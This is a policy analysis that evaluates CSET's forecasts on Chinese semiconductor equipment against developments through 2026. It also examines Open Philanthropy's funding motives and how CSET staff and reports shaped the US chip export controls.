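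Khan said in 2021 that China's best prospects were outside lithography, and he was right. He also wrote that China wasn't making a comprehensive effort to build its own equipment for 16 nm and below, but this was out of date almost immediately. SiCarrier started that same year and now works only on equipment for 7 nm and below. It says its tools are in production or on trial in most of China's advanced fabs, though nobody has verified this. Naura increased its share of the physical vapor deposition market from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024, and was the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA.

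Khan suggested that China might give up and import chips if it had to replace every kind of equipment at once. The supplier countries never fully forced it to do so, but China shows little sign of giving up. Since late 2025, officials have generally expected at least half the equipment in new Chinese fabs to be domestic, with some leeway for advanced fabs. YMTC bought about half its equipment from American companies before the 2022 controls, and it reportedly plans to equip its third fab entirely with Chinese tools.

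American Affairs goes further and says the whole chokepoint strategy has "failed". That's fair for ordinary etching and deposition tools but not for lithography, since the same article says SMIC still depends on ASML's machines for its best chips. Even the leaders of China's chip industry are less confident. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the software company Empyrean described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak". They had a reason to sound worried because they were calling for consolidation, but SMIC and YMTC are also two of the tool industry's biggest customers.

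### SMIC at 7 nm and beyond

CSET forecast that Chinese fabs could not advance past the 7 nm node if China couldn't buy EUV machines, or past 90 nm if it lost access to advanced equipment altogether. People sometimes confuse these two limits.

SMIC's 7 nm chips fit the first forecast well. In 2023 the Hoover Institution listed only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to make chips below 10 nm on a commercial scale, and noted one exception, an SMIC chip for mining cryptocurrency. Then Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. This was roughly what Khan had said a fab could do with immersion machines, though many people took it as proof that export controls had failed. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* points out that SMIC made its 7 nm chips on ASML machines that China had stockpiled before restrictions took effect.

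The same chips are not evidence against the 90 nm forecast, because it assumed a cutoff of DUV machines that never happened. According to the AI Futures Project, China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024. The Netherlands has required export licenses for all but the oldest immersion models since September 2024, but some Chinese fabs can still buy an immersion model good enough for 7 nm.

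Khan didn't anticipate the volume. In 2020 SMIC was making 6,000 wafers a month at 14 nm. American Affairs estimates that SMIC now has enough ASML machines for about 70,000 a month at 7 nm and below, and that all Chinese companies together could be close to 100,000 by the end of 2026.

Estimates of China's AI chip output depend heavily on how many good chips SMIC gets from each wafer, a number it doesn't publish. An analyst cited in the article assumed 30 good AI chips per wafer, which gives three million chips from 100,000 wafers. But according to the article, SMIC reportedly gets fewer than ten good Ascend chips from a wafer with room for about sixty. At nine per wafer, the same 100,000 wafers would give only 900,000 chips.

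SMIC also hasn't closed the gap with TSMC. Khan described SMIC's 14 nm production as three generations and six years behind TSMC's 5 nm. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips, so SMIC's 7 nm chips are again three generations behind, and TSMC started making 7 nm chips eight years ago.

It is harder to say whether SMIC has got past 7 nm. In December 2025 the website TechPowerUp reported that SMIC was making chips in volume on a new 5 nm-class process called N+3. American Affairs was skeptical because of rumors in China that the real 5 nm chips came from TSMC through third parties. As of early 2026 it knew of no teardown clearly showing that SMIC had made a 5 nm chip at commercial scale. In June the AI Futures Project wrote that SMIC apparently didn't have a viable yield at 5 nm. In August Tom's Hardware described N+3 as the process behind Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor.

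These accounts are compatible if N+3 is a real process with poor yields. Node names are also imprecise, so N+3 chips could be denser than SMIC's earlier ones but less dense than TSMC's 5 nm chips. Fabs without EUV can therefore probably already make chips more advanced than 7 nm, though they still can't do so economically. Khan didn't say whether his 7 nm limit applied to what fabs could make at all or only to what they could make economically.

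Khan also thought there was little risk of Chinese companies diverting equipment to fabs that weren't supposed to have it. That judgment now looks too confident. Huawei's own fabs are using some ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024, and according to American Affairs, the company probably got some of them through third parties.

### Taiwan and Arizona

In an April 2020 Brookings paper, Khan and Flynn argued that decades of experience and tens of thousands of specialists would make TSMC, Samsung and Intel hard to dislodge. Nobody has dislodged them. TSMC's 2025 revenue was $122 billion, about 15 times SMIC's 2024 revenue.

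The claim about places is harder to judge. Khan warned that the United States could lose all its leading-edge capacity, which hasn't happened. TSMC's first Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024 on a 4 nm process, a refinement of its 5 nm one, so the plant is more or less what TSMC announced in 2020. Congress had also funded chip subsidies in 2022. Khan had recommended both kinds of support, so it would be unfair to count the warning as a failed prediction.

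TSMC's most advanced production remains in Taiwan, despite the company's new fab in Arizona. TSMC started making 2 nm chips in Taiwan about a year after the Arizona fab opened, which left the American plant two nodes behind. This is what one would expect if the newest node stays in Taiwan mainly because TSMC's engineers are there.

BCG and SIA's figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm, which still circulates, is for 2019. SMIC's 7 nm lines and TSMC's Arizona fab have since added capacity below 10 nm outside Taiwan, so the share has very likely fallen. In 2020 TSMC announced 20,000 wafers a month for Arizona, less than a third of the capacity that American Affairs attributes to SMIC. If those numbers are roughly right, China has done more than the United States to reduce Taiwan's share. A 5 nm cut-off would exclude most of SMIC's output and probably give Taiwan a higher share,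 and it is the more relevant measure for a company like Nvidia.

### Why partial controls leave some forecasts untested

Several of Khan's strongest predictions were that China's advanced capacity would freeze or shrink if the supplier countries stopped selling this equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restricted a lot of equipment from 2022 on, but they left gaps, gave Chinese fabs time to stockpile, and mostly let companies keep servicing what they had already sold. China's advanced capacity then grew about tenfold. This growth doesn't refute the predictions, because the supplier countries never fully stopped selling the equipment.

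Partial controls may not have had even part of the predicted effect. A Chinese fab with plenty of ASML machines can risk trying a Chinese etching tool, and the possibility of further controls gives it a reason to. A fab that had lost its lithography machines would have little use for the etching tool. Partial controls could therefore speed up Chinese toolmakers even if complete ones would have slowed them down, so the record since 2022 may not show even the direction of the effect Khan predicted.

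It is very hard to say how much of the rise from 8% to 23.2% that Yole reports would have happened without export controls. CSIS notes that Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, before the main controls, and that AMEC got money from the national chip fund in 2015. American Affairs argues that Chinese fabs would have stayed reluctant to use domestic tools if the controls hadn't forced them. Both are probably right, since the toolmakers had money before 2022 but were short of customers.

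Khan's ten-year forecasts are also a poor test of his reasoning, because he did not tie them to any policy. If China still lacks a competitive lithography industry at the end of 2029, his forecast will have been correct, but we still won't know whether it was for the reasons he gave.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, could change this. It would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese companies, and servicing the ones they already own. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. It had not become law by August. If it passed and the allies went along, Khan's 2019 condition would nearly be met. By then, however, the 90 nm figure might be wrong, because Chinese fabs could fall back on Aishengna's 28 nm machines, provided that Aishengna could still get its Japanese parts.

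### The claims and how they stand

In this table, "untested" means that the condition attached to the claim was never met.

| Claim | Date | Condition | Evidence through 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competitive Chinese lithography industry within a decade | Dec 2019 | None stated | About five immersion machines planned for 2026, still in testing | On course, but at some risk before Dec 2029 |
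| Deposition, etching and process control are secondary chokepoints | Dec 2019 | None stated | Chinese firms have 11% of dry etching and 7% of deposition worldwide | Weakened, except for the most advanced tools and much of process control |
| Chinese fabs fall back to 90 nm | Dec 2019 | No access to advanced equipment | Imports of immersion machines continued | Untested |
| TSMC, Samsung and Intel are hard to dislodge | Apr 2020 | None stated | SMIC is still three generations behind TSMC in volume production | Right |
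| No commercial Chinese EUV for at least a decade | Jan 2021 | None stated | A prototype makes light but no chips | On course; runs to Jan 2031 |
| Chinese fabs get no further than 7 nm | Jan 2021 | No EUV sales | 7 nm in volume; 5 nm-class chips with doubtful yields | Right about economical production, doubtful as an absolute limit |
| China's advanced capacity freezes or shrinks | Jan 2021 | Joint controls on equipment | Partial controls; capacity grew about tenfold | Untested |
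| SMEE introduces a 28 nm immersion machine soon | Jan 2021 | None stated | SMIC began testing one in 2025, probably from Yuliangsheng | Wrong; too favorable to China |
| China's best prospects are in equipment other than lithography | Jan 2021 | None stated | Large gains in etching, deposition and testing | Right |
| No comprehensive Chinese effort on equipment for 16 nm and below in the near term | Jan 2021 | None stated | SiCarrier started in 2021 and works on 7 nm and below | Soon out of date |
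| Little risk of fabs diverting equipment | Jan 2021 | None stated | Huawei probably obtained ASML machines through third parties | Too confident |
| The US share of leading-edge capacity could disappear | Jan 2021 | None stated, but written before the subsidies | TSMC makes 4 nm chips in Arizona | Hasn't happened, partly because policy changed |
| Catching up in equipment is hard but "not impossible" | Mar 2021 | Depends on five accelerants | All five have helped China | Too vague to fail, though the list was good |

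## What the funders' own documents say

Most of the claims in that table came from CSET, which got most of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The foundation's staff worried about catastrophes from advanced AI, so it isn't obvious why they would fund research on chipmaking equipment. They published a page about each grant and several essays about their approach. These show fairly clearly what the staff hoped to get from CSET, but much less clearly whether they had chips in mind.

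### The grants

In January 2019 the foundation awarded Georgetown University $55 million to launch CSET, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its page about the grant. Three more grants followed:

| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launching CSET |
| January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
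| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| August 2021 or later | $3.33 million over three years | A study of biology research that could also help someone cause harm |

The August 2021 date comes from Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Good Ventures was Open Philanthropy's largest funding partner.

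CSET announced an increase of $42 million, about $3 million more than the August grant. The likeliest explanation is that it included the biology project, which Open Philanthropy funded separately through its biosecurity program. The two grants add up to $42.25 million, and CSET's announcement refers to "agreements" in the plural. All four come to $105.25 million, which fits CSET's statement that its total funding would exceed $100 million between 2019 and 2025. (CSET also had money from the Hewlett Foundation and a university network.)

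None of these grants was specifically for work on chips. Open Philanthropy described the August grant as general support, so CSET could decide how to spend it. By then CSET had published more than 120 reports, of which about eight were its main chip papers. Dewey Murdick, who had become CSET's director, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and the new one a "validation". He may be right, but he was describing the funder's opinion of his own organization and all of its work, not just the chip papers.

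### Why Open Philanthropy chose CSET

Open Philanthropy wrote on the 2019 grant page that it expected AI to be good for society overall but saw risks from accidents and deliberate misuse. It thought people would ask governments to do more about AI if the technology kept improving quickly. It also thought nobody could yet foresee the details that would determine whether a funding decision or a new rule helped or hurt. The foundation therefore wanted officials to have good advisers before they needed them.

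At the launch, Matheny similarly said there was "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply", according to *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology*.

The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny. He had run IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about him, and concluded that he was "respected and considered well-informed and credible in the relevant circles". It did not name the people it asked.

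Open Philanthropy also thought Matheny was unusually attentive to risks from new technology and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money. He had worked in global health for many years. The foundation thought he combined these interests with security credentials "to a unique degree".

Several of the other founding staff had similar credentials. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. They had all built their reputations before CSET published its first chip paper in December 2019. The founders' reputations gave CSET credibility at the start, which is partly why Open Philanthropy chose them.

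The foundation was also open about wanting influence. According to the grant page, one of CSET's goals was to prepare its staff and students for key roles in the policy community. Some of them later took government posts.

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, gave an example in late 2020 of what he hoped such work could achieve. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* opens with the breakup of the Soviet Union. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force whose members included Ash Carter, later the US defense secretary. Carter and others wrote a report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed after the meeting to help draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of warheads.

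In that example, a foundation paid for expert research, made an introduction, and ended up contributing to a law. Muehlhauser's use of the example shows that he thought philanthropy could make a big difference in national-security policy. He did not claim that AI risks resembled loose nuclear weapons, and he wrote in a footnote that he wasn't suggesting aggressive arms control for AI.

### What it was afraid of

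Open Philanthropy listed several ways the grant could go wrong. The risks of advanced AI were speculative, so it might be too early for anyone to give officials useful advice. A new organization could run into unforeseen problems. Matheny might leave, in which case the foundation would have to reconsider its support. After he left, the foundation still gave CSET $38.92 million, and its short page about that grant doesn't discuss the change of director.

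Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might encourage heavy government involvement in AI, including regulation, just by drawing attention to AI as a security issue. It thought such involvement could be premature and harmful, but it trusted CSET to communicate carefully.

CSET advised restricting a multibillion-dollar trade, but its advice still fits the foundation's caution about regulating AI fairly well. The restrictions were on machines that make chips, and Matheny and Flynn had both advised against export controls on most AI software. An American AI company could have carried on much as before under the equipment controls they wanted.

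### Did the funder have chips in mind?

Open Philanthropy listed CSET's subjects on the grant page as "AI, computing, and potentially other high-impact emerging technologies". "Computing" could mean chips, cloud services or quantum computers. The foundation did not mention export controls there.

In January 2019, the month of the award, Matheny had already written a letter urging the Commerce Department to control chipmaking equipment. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced the grant on February 28 and linked to the full grant page. The foundation's staff could have known about the letter before then.

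CSET's director was already recommending equipment controls when the foundation's money arrived, so CSET is unlikely to have come to the idea only after long research funded by the foundation. The later papers added evidence and detail. This doesn't show that the foundation funded CSET to get chip controls. The director of a new think tank has opinions on many subjects, and the foundation may have ignored this one.

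Muehlhauser's 2020 essay is the best guide to what the funder thought once CSET had started publishing on chips. He was interested in "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wrote that it was hard to know which nearer-term goals would make transformative AI go better. For instance, strict rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

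He called this "sign uncertainty", because nobody knew whether the effect would be positive or negative, and he worked through an example. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. Now suppose the chance of doing nothing is only 40%, and there is a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit becomes

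0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units

and each unit costs $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is only half as good a use of money.

Muehlhauser didn't apply this to chip controls, though they seem a good example. Controls could keep powerful AI from a government that would misuse it, or they could make that government race harder. If he had decided by 2020 that they were clearly worth pursuing, this essay would have been a natural place to say so. The goals he did name were better methods for making AI systems work as intended and wider awareness of how hard that is. He classed the grants to CSET separately, as advice and training for governments on matters such as technological competition between great powers.

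He did praise CSET's chip research. He listed "data-driven analyses of semiconductor supply chains" among work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, citing a 2020 work by Khan as an example. In a footnote to the list, he added that each item had presumably helped only very slightly, and that there was usually some doubt about whether it had helped at all. He was praising the analysis, and someone could value Khan's figures without agreeing with his recommendations.

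### The worry about superiority

On the 2019 grant page, Open Philanthropy wrote that people in national security were often "overly focused on technological superiority", which is hard to reconcile with the chip papers. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security.

Danzig argued that having better technology than its rivals doesn't in itself make a country safe. It does nothing to prevent accidents, or what he called emergent effects, which come from a whole system and can't be seen in any one part of it. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy thought some of the worst AI risks were of these two kinds, including arms races and crises in which a country strikes first for fear of losing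 its weapons. It warned that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make these risks much worse.

CSET then published a series of papers on how to keep China behind in advanced chips. In January 2021 Khan wrote that public research funding would "consolidate and extend" the American and allied lead, and that continued chip sales would help keep those countries' industries preeminent. An official who cared only about staying ahead of China could have used nearly all of his advice.

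The simplest of several compatible possible explanations is that the funder let CSET reach its own conclusions. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen wrote that when the foundation made its early grants, it was so uncertain about what would help that it gave grantees a lot of freedom, and that many of them disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them. Murdick likewise said that the funding let researchers choose the most important topics without short-term deliverables. If so, the chip papers are what one might expect from a think tank full of former security officials, whatever its funder thought about superiority.

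The foundation objected to being *overly* focused on superiority and to pursuing it single-mindedly, but not to being ahead. Muehlhauser's question about countries with lower safety standards suggests a reason to want a lead, since helping others catch up could be dangerous if the most careful developers are in democracies.

By 2025 the foundation's leaders held a similar view. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. They also wrote that governments had prioritized AI competition and access to chips since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Their own view may have changed in the same period, so their essay is poor evidence of what the foundation believed in 2019.

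### Khan's proposal to monitor AI chips

The best attempt to reconcile the two aims is in Khan's own brief on export controls, in a box of less than a page called "An AI Governance Proposal". Khan suggested that the United States and its allies should first find out who was buying the chips that can train advanced AI, and restrict those chips only if necessary.

Companies would report the buyers, types and quantities of AI chips sold to or within "countries of concern". Quarterly reports might be enough, to limit paperwork. The United States already required some reporting for exports to China, Russia and Venezuela, but not for chips shipped from other countries. This was a large gap because most advanced AI chips came from fabs in Taiwan.

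The reports would cover only sufficiently powerful chips. Khan suggested including AI chips for servers but leaving out phone chips and ordinary processors. He also suggested limiting the reports to chips with FinFET transistors, typically 16 nm or below.

Governments could then withhold chips from anyone they found developing or using AI "unsafely or unethically" in ways that might cause a "race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". They could also withhold chips for military uses. Khan also wanted cloud companies to vet customers who made very large purchases.

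He offered several legal routes. The United States could act alone through the foreign direct product rule, which he called the simplest and most powerful option. It could also work with Taiwan and South Korea to monitor chips as they left the fabs. Controlling chip designs would be weaker, because a Chinese company with a design of its own could still have TSMC make the chips.

This gives the equipment controls a purpose besides superiority. As long as China had to import its AI chips, foreign governments could see roughly how much computing power each Chinese buyer had. In principle, a government could use that position to discourage reckless AI development without trying to stop Chinese AI altogether.

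The proposal answers some of the funder's worries better than others:

| Worry on the 2019 grant page | Khan's answer in January 2021 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with advanced AI | Withhold chips from unsafe developers | Leaves out developers in the US and allied countries |
| Arms races | Refuse chips for military uses | May provoke the other side to race harder |
| Premature regulation | Collect reports first and restrict later | Vetting cloud customers would affect companies at home |
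| Too much focus on superiority | Keep selling chips to civilians | The brief also aims to extend the allied lead |

Leaving out American developers is a serious gap. Several of the leading AI companies were American, and an accident at one of them could be as bad as an accident in China. A race to the bottom also needs at least two competitors, and this plan would restrain only one.

Khan also did not explain how governments would know that a developer was unsafe. A sales report can show that a company bought 10,000 chips, but not how it tests its models. Governments would need inspections, informants or published research to find that out.

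His own example was about ordinary national security. He imagined a foreign government using AI to find software flaws for cyberattacks on the United States and its allies. The allies and the United States would withhold chips from that government while building AI for their own defense, which might give America the advantage. That could be good policy, but it is a plan for beating a rival and has little to do with preventing accidents.

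The safety argument is also a small part of the brief. The executive summary recommends monitoring chip exports, but its examples of dangerous uses are military AI, cryptography, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. It doesn't mention Khan's worry about AI developers cutting corners on safety. He seems to have had a real interest in AI safety but not to have made it his main argument to officials. The brief can't show whether he thought it less important or just less persuasive to them.

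### People with links to both worlds

The clearest link between Open Philanthropy and CSET is Helen Toner, who had been a senior research analyst at the foundation, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy. She then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, before joining CSET as director of strategy and plans. The foundation disclosed all this on the grant page. A funder naturally finds it easier to trust an organization with a former colleague in a senior job, but nothing on the page indicates that Toner contributed to the chip papers.

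According to his Open Philanthropy biography, Muehlhauser had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which works on the dangers of AI more capable than humans. He investigated the 2019 grant and both 2021 general-support grants. So someone with a long-standing concern about AI catastrophe recommended most of CSET's money.

There is much less evidence about Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan. The 2019 grant page lists seven of Matheny's founding colleagues, but not Flynn or Khan. They wrote the Brookings paper together, and Khan thanked Flynn for help with the January 2021 brief. This shows that they worked closely together on chips, but not that either had a connection with the funder beyond working at an organization it funded.

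Khan's endnotes also cite work by Dafoe, whose research Open Philanthropy funded. In the 2021 brief, a note to the AI governance box briefly explains why chokepoints give leverage and cites Ding and Dafoe. For the cyberattack example, Khan cites another paper co-written by Dafoe, on how the balance between attack and defense changes with scale. In a footnote to the 2020 essay, Open Philanthropy listed grants for Dafoe's work at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018, and another to his Oxford center in 2020.

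The same foundation therefore supported both CSET and the academic whose theory CSET borrowed. Such overlap is common in a small field, and the list doesn't show which papers the grants paid for. But CSET and the Oxford researchers were not entirely independent of each other when they agreed that chips were strategic.

CSET was also one of several security institutions on the list. The footnote lists 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020, and the foundation roughly estimates that 22 of them went almost entirely to AI governance. These included grants to CSIS, RAND and the Wilson Center, and two to the Center for a New American Security for Danzig's work in 2017 and 2018. So the foundation was funding people with standing in security circles before CSET existed, and well before anyone at CSET wrote about chips.

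### What the documents can't show about motive

The grant pages are public explanations. Muehlhauser didn't write them, but he and CSET's staff reviewed them before publication. An organization that wants to be useful to officials of both parties has good reason not to dwell on its funder's more speculative worries. A funder that hopes to influence policy might also leave out specific plans, especially if they could upset a foreign government. The absence of chip controls from the pages is therefore only weak evidence that nobody at the foundation was thinking about them.

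The documents fit at least two accounts. In the first, Open Philanthropy wanted a trusted source of advice on AI, hired well, and got chip research because CSET's staff thought it mattered. In the second, some of the foundation's staff already saw chips as a way to govern AI and were glad to fund a director who agreed. The first has more direct support, since it matches the reasons the foundation gave and the doubts Muehlhauser was still expressing in late 2020, but the second is still plausible given Matheny's letter. The two also overlap, because a funder can like a grantee's ideas without having asked for them.

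Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024), complained in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that people in communities close to this foundation had a growing number of misconceptions about what its AI grants were for. He pointed out that it had limited money, staff and knowledge, and turned down most of what it saw. He has an interest in how people see the foundation, but his point is a good reason not to infer much from what it didn't fund or mention.

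Private records may contain better evidence. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that the grant agreement sets out CSET's mission. That agreement, or the foundation's internal case for the 2019 grant, might show whether "computing" meant chips. Messages between Matheny and the foundation from late 2018, when he was presumably planning both CSET and his letter to the Commerce Department, would be even more useful.

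## Whether the reports brought influence in Washington

In October 2022, about a year and a half after CSET published the last of its main chip papers, the United States imposed sweeping chip controls on China. By then several people from CSET had gone to work in the White House. This sequence suggests that the papers led to the controls and that the foundation behind CSET gained influence through its funding, but it doesn't prove either.

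The conclusion that the reports brought influence in Washington depends on three claims: that officials used the reports, that the reports raised CSET's standing among national-security people, and that this standing helped AI-risk funders pursue their own aims. Each could be true without the next, since an official can use a table from a paper without thinking better of its author, and a think tank can win respect for views its funder doesn't share.

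### Who used the reports

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) made the clearest official use of the reports. Its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), part of its March final report, urged the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion lithography machines to China. It cited Khan's January 2021 brief on what immersion machines can make, and again on atomic layer etching tools, which NSCAI thought the United States could control with Japan and the United Kingdom. Khan's table of chokepoints lists the same three countries.

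Other parts of the blueprint resemble Khan's advice without citing him. The commission warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would substantially damage the American industry. It also wanted companies to report their sales of high-end AI chips to China every quarter, including the buyers and quantities, much as Khan had proposed.

This endorsement was not independent, because Jason Matheny, then CSET's director, is listed in NSCAI's *Final Report* as one of its 15 commissioners and had been urging equipment controls since his 2019 letter to the Commerce Department. The commission also seems to have favored the controls before Khan's brief came out. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, a blog post by a former intern, names NSCAI, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as having already suggested them. The post refers to Mark Esper as defense secretary,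 so it probably dates from 2020. Khan's brief therefore probably gave the commission details for a position it already held.

The post also shows how CSET's numbers could lose their context when repeated. It says that without cutting-edge manufacturing technology, China would have to outspend the United States and its allies 25 to 1. In CSET's cost model, that multiple applies to 65 nm chips, a much older generation than the 14 nm chips SMIC was already making.

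Later studies used CSET mainly as a source of facts about the industry. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) lists 16 reports it uses to describe the American competitive position, including two from CSET and five from the Semiconductor Industry Association, alone or with partners. In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, Harvard's Belfer Center cites CSET's supply-chain report and an industry report as evidence that the American share of chip fabrication had declined. These citations show that researchers trusted CSET's data, but they are little evidence that researchers accepted its policy advice, because someone who opposed export controls could have cited the same figures.

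Khan also testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee at a hearing on competition with China, according to CSET. His CSET colleague Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control regime to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. An invitation to testify is decent evidence of standing, but committees ignore the advice of many witnesses.

### How the controls compare with the advice

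A better test of influence is whether governments did what CSET recommended. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and make its own (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023). The Dutch and Japanese governments followed with controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

| CSET's advice | What governments did | How close |
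|---|---|---|
| Refuse China EUV machines | The Dutch had already withheld them since 2019 | Same policy, but it predates CSET's papers |
| Refuse China immersion machines | The Dutch and Japanese restricted some models | Partial |
| Control other equipment, with 16 nm as one possible threshold | The United States restricted support for fabs making FinFET chips | Close |
| Control parts for Chinese toolmakers | The United States barred exports of American items for making chip equipment in China | Close |
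| Keep selling chips to most civilian buyers | The United States cut off the best AI chips but not ordinary ones | Departs on AI chips |
| Monitor sales of AI chips | New American rules in 2023 included reporting on some permitted chips | Fairly close, a year later |
| Act with the Netherlands and Japan | The United States went first and they joined later | Departs at the start |

The closest matches are in the details of the equipment rules. According to Lawfare, the 2022 rule barred Americans from providing services at fabs that make chips with FinFET transistors, introduced at about the 16 nm node. Khan had suggested refusing licenses to any fab working at 16 nm or below. But FinFET is an obvious technical boundary, and an engineer who had never heard of CSET could easily have chosen it. The rule also covered advanced memory fabs, though CSET had expected memory design to fade as a chokepoint.

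The policy fell well short of the advice on immersion machines. CSET and the commission both wanted to deny them to China, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) identifies Chinese purchases of them as the critical gap in the 2022 controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese spending with the five biggest toolmakers rose 66% between 2022 and 2024. If officials were working from CSET's list, they failed to get one of its most important items. Khan had warned that the Dutch might not agree.

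It's hard to say exactly how closely the allies' rules matched the advice. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* notes that the Dutch government might never publish some changes, such as a switch from judging license applications case by case to presuming denial. It is also unclear how far the allies limited repairs. Dutch and Japanese companies could keep servicing machines in China, but Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, says the allies did restrict major repairs.

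Khan wanted most Chinese civilians to be able to keep buying chips, and he wanted governments to monitor AI chips before restricting them. The 2022 rule instead cut Chinese customers in general off from Nvidia's best training chips. Nvidia then designed a chip for China that stayed just inside the limits. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the Commerce Department found that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models and tightened the rules in October 2023.

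U.S. policy departed from Khan's advice less than it first appears. Khan mainly warned against a broad ban that would hand Chinese chipmakers a huge market, and the United States never banned ordinary chips. The October 2023 rules also moved toward his monitoring proposal. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, cited a Reuters story that companies would have to report shipments of chips they could still sell.

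Estevez's reasoning differed more from CSET's than the rule itself did. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he called the argument that selling China chips keeps it dependent on American technology "specious". He thought access would be fine only until Chinese companies learned to make the technology themselves and undercut the market. Khan and Flynn's whole aim in their Brookings paper was to keep China dependent, though they wanted to combine chip sales with strict equipment controls.

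The second Trump administration has since let Nvidia sell China the H200, which Estevez said was "multiples better" than his limit allowed. The decision brings policy closer to CSET's earlier advice on chip sales, but Estevez attributed it to a transactional president.

The Biden administration first asked the Dutch and Japanese to join its chip export controls. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, they did not agree quickly, and the White House went ahead knowing that this would hurt American companies. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) described a trade-off between acting at once and spending more time bringing allies along. Waiting would have given Chinese fabs longer to stockpile, though they stockpiled anyway while the allies were deciding.

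Officials seem to have accepted that they needed the allies, but not that they had to wait for them. Khan's brief had allowed for acting without them by keeping the foreign direct product rule in reserve. Estevez said that some governments preferred that Washington use the rule, because they could then blame the Americans for lost sales.

### Who moved into government

Influence can also travel through people, and here the evidence is stronger than the citations. These are the best-documented moves:

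| Person | At CSET | Later roles |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | White House technology and national-security policy from 2021; head of RAND from July 2022 |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow and main chip author | Director at the National Security Council; adviser to the House China committee; counselor to the Commerce secretary |
| Ben Buchanan | Senior fellow | Director at the National Security Council, then White House special adviser for AI |
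| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Head of technology policy at the National Security Council; later Anthropic |
| Remco Zwetsloot | Member of the launch team | Co-founder of the Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in government |

ARLIS, a University of Maryland research lab, confirms that Khan moved from CSET to the National Security Council, and IFP gives his later government posts. These jobs gave him a chance to work on the policy he had written about, but neither biography lists the rules he worked on. CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) describes Buchanan's similar path.

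Matheny left the White House for RAND about three months before the October 2022 rule came out. He could have helped to prepare it, but he wasn't there for the final decisions.

WIRED described such officials as scholars whose ideas became policy unusually quickly. Several former officials told the magazine that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to making the chip strategy happen. The same article reports that the White House wanted to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did. If so, the office that employed former CSET researchers was less cautious than CSET's published advice. The researchers may have changed their minds in government, and Khan has since defended controls on AI chips.

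These careers are weaker evidence that the reports themselves had influence. An administration that already wants chip controls will naturally hire people who have written about them. Chhabra, Buchanan and Matheny also had reputations that didn't depend on chip papers. Khan is the best example of someone whose chip research plausibly led to a government job, since he came to CSET from intellectual-property law at technology companies, but even in his case the order of events at most suggests a connection.

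### Would policy have gone the same way without CSET?

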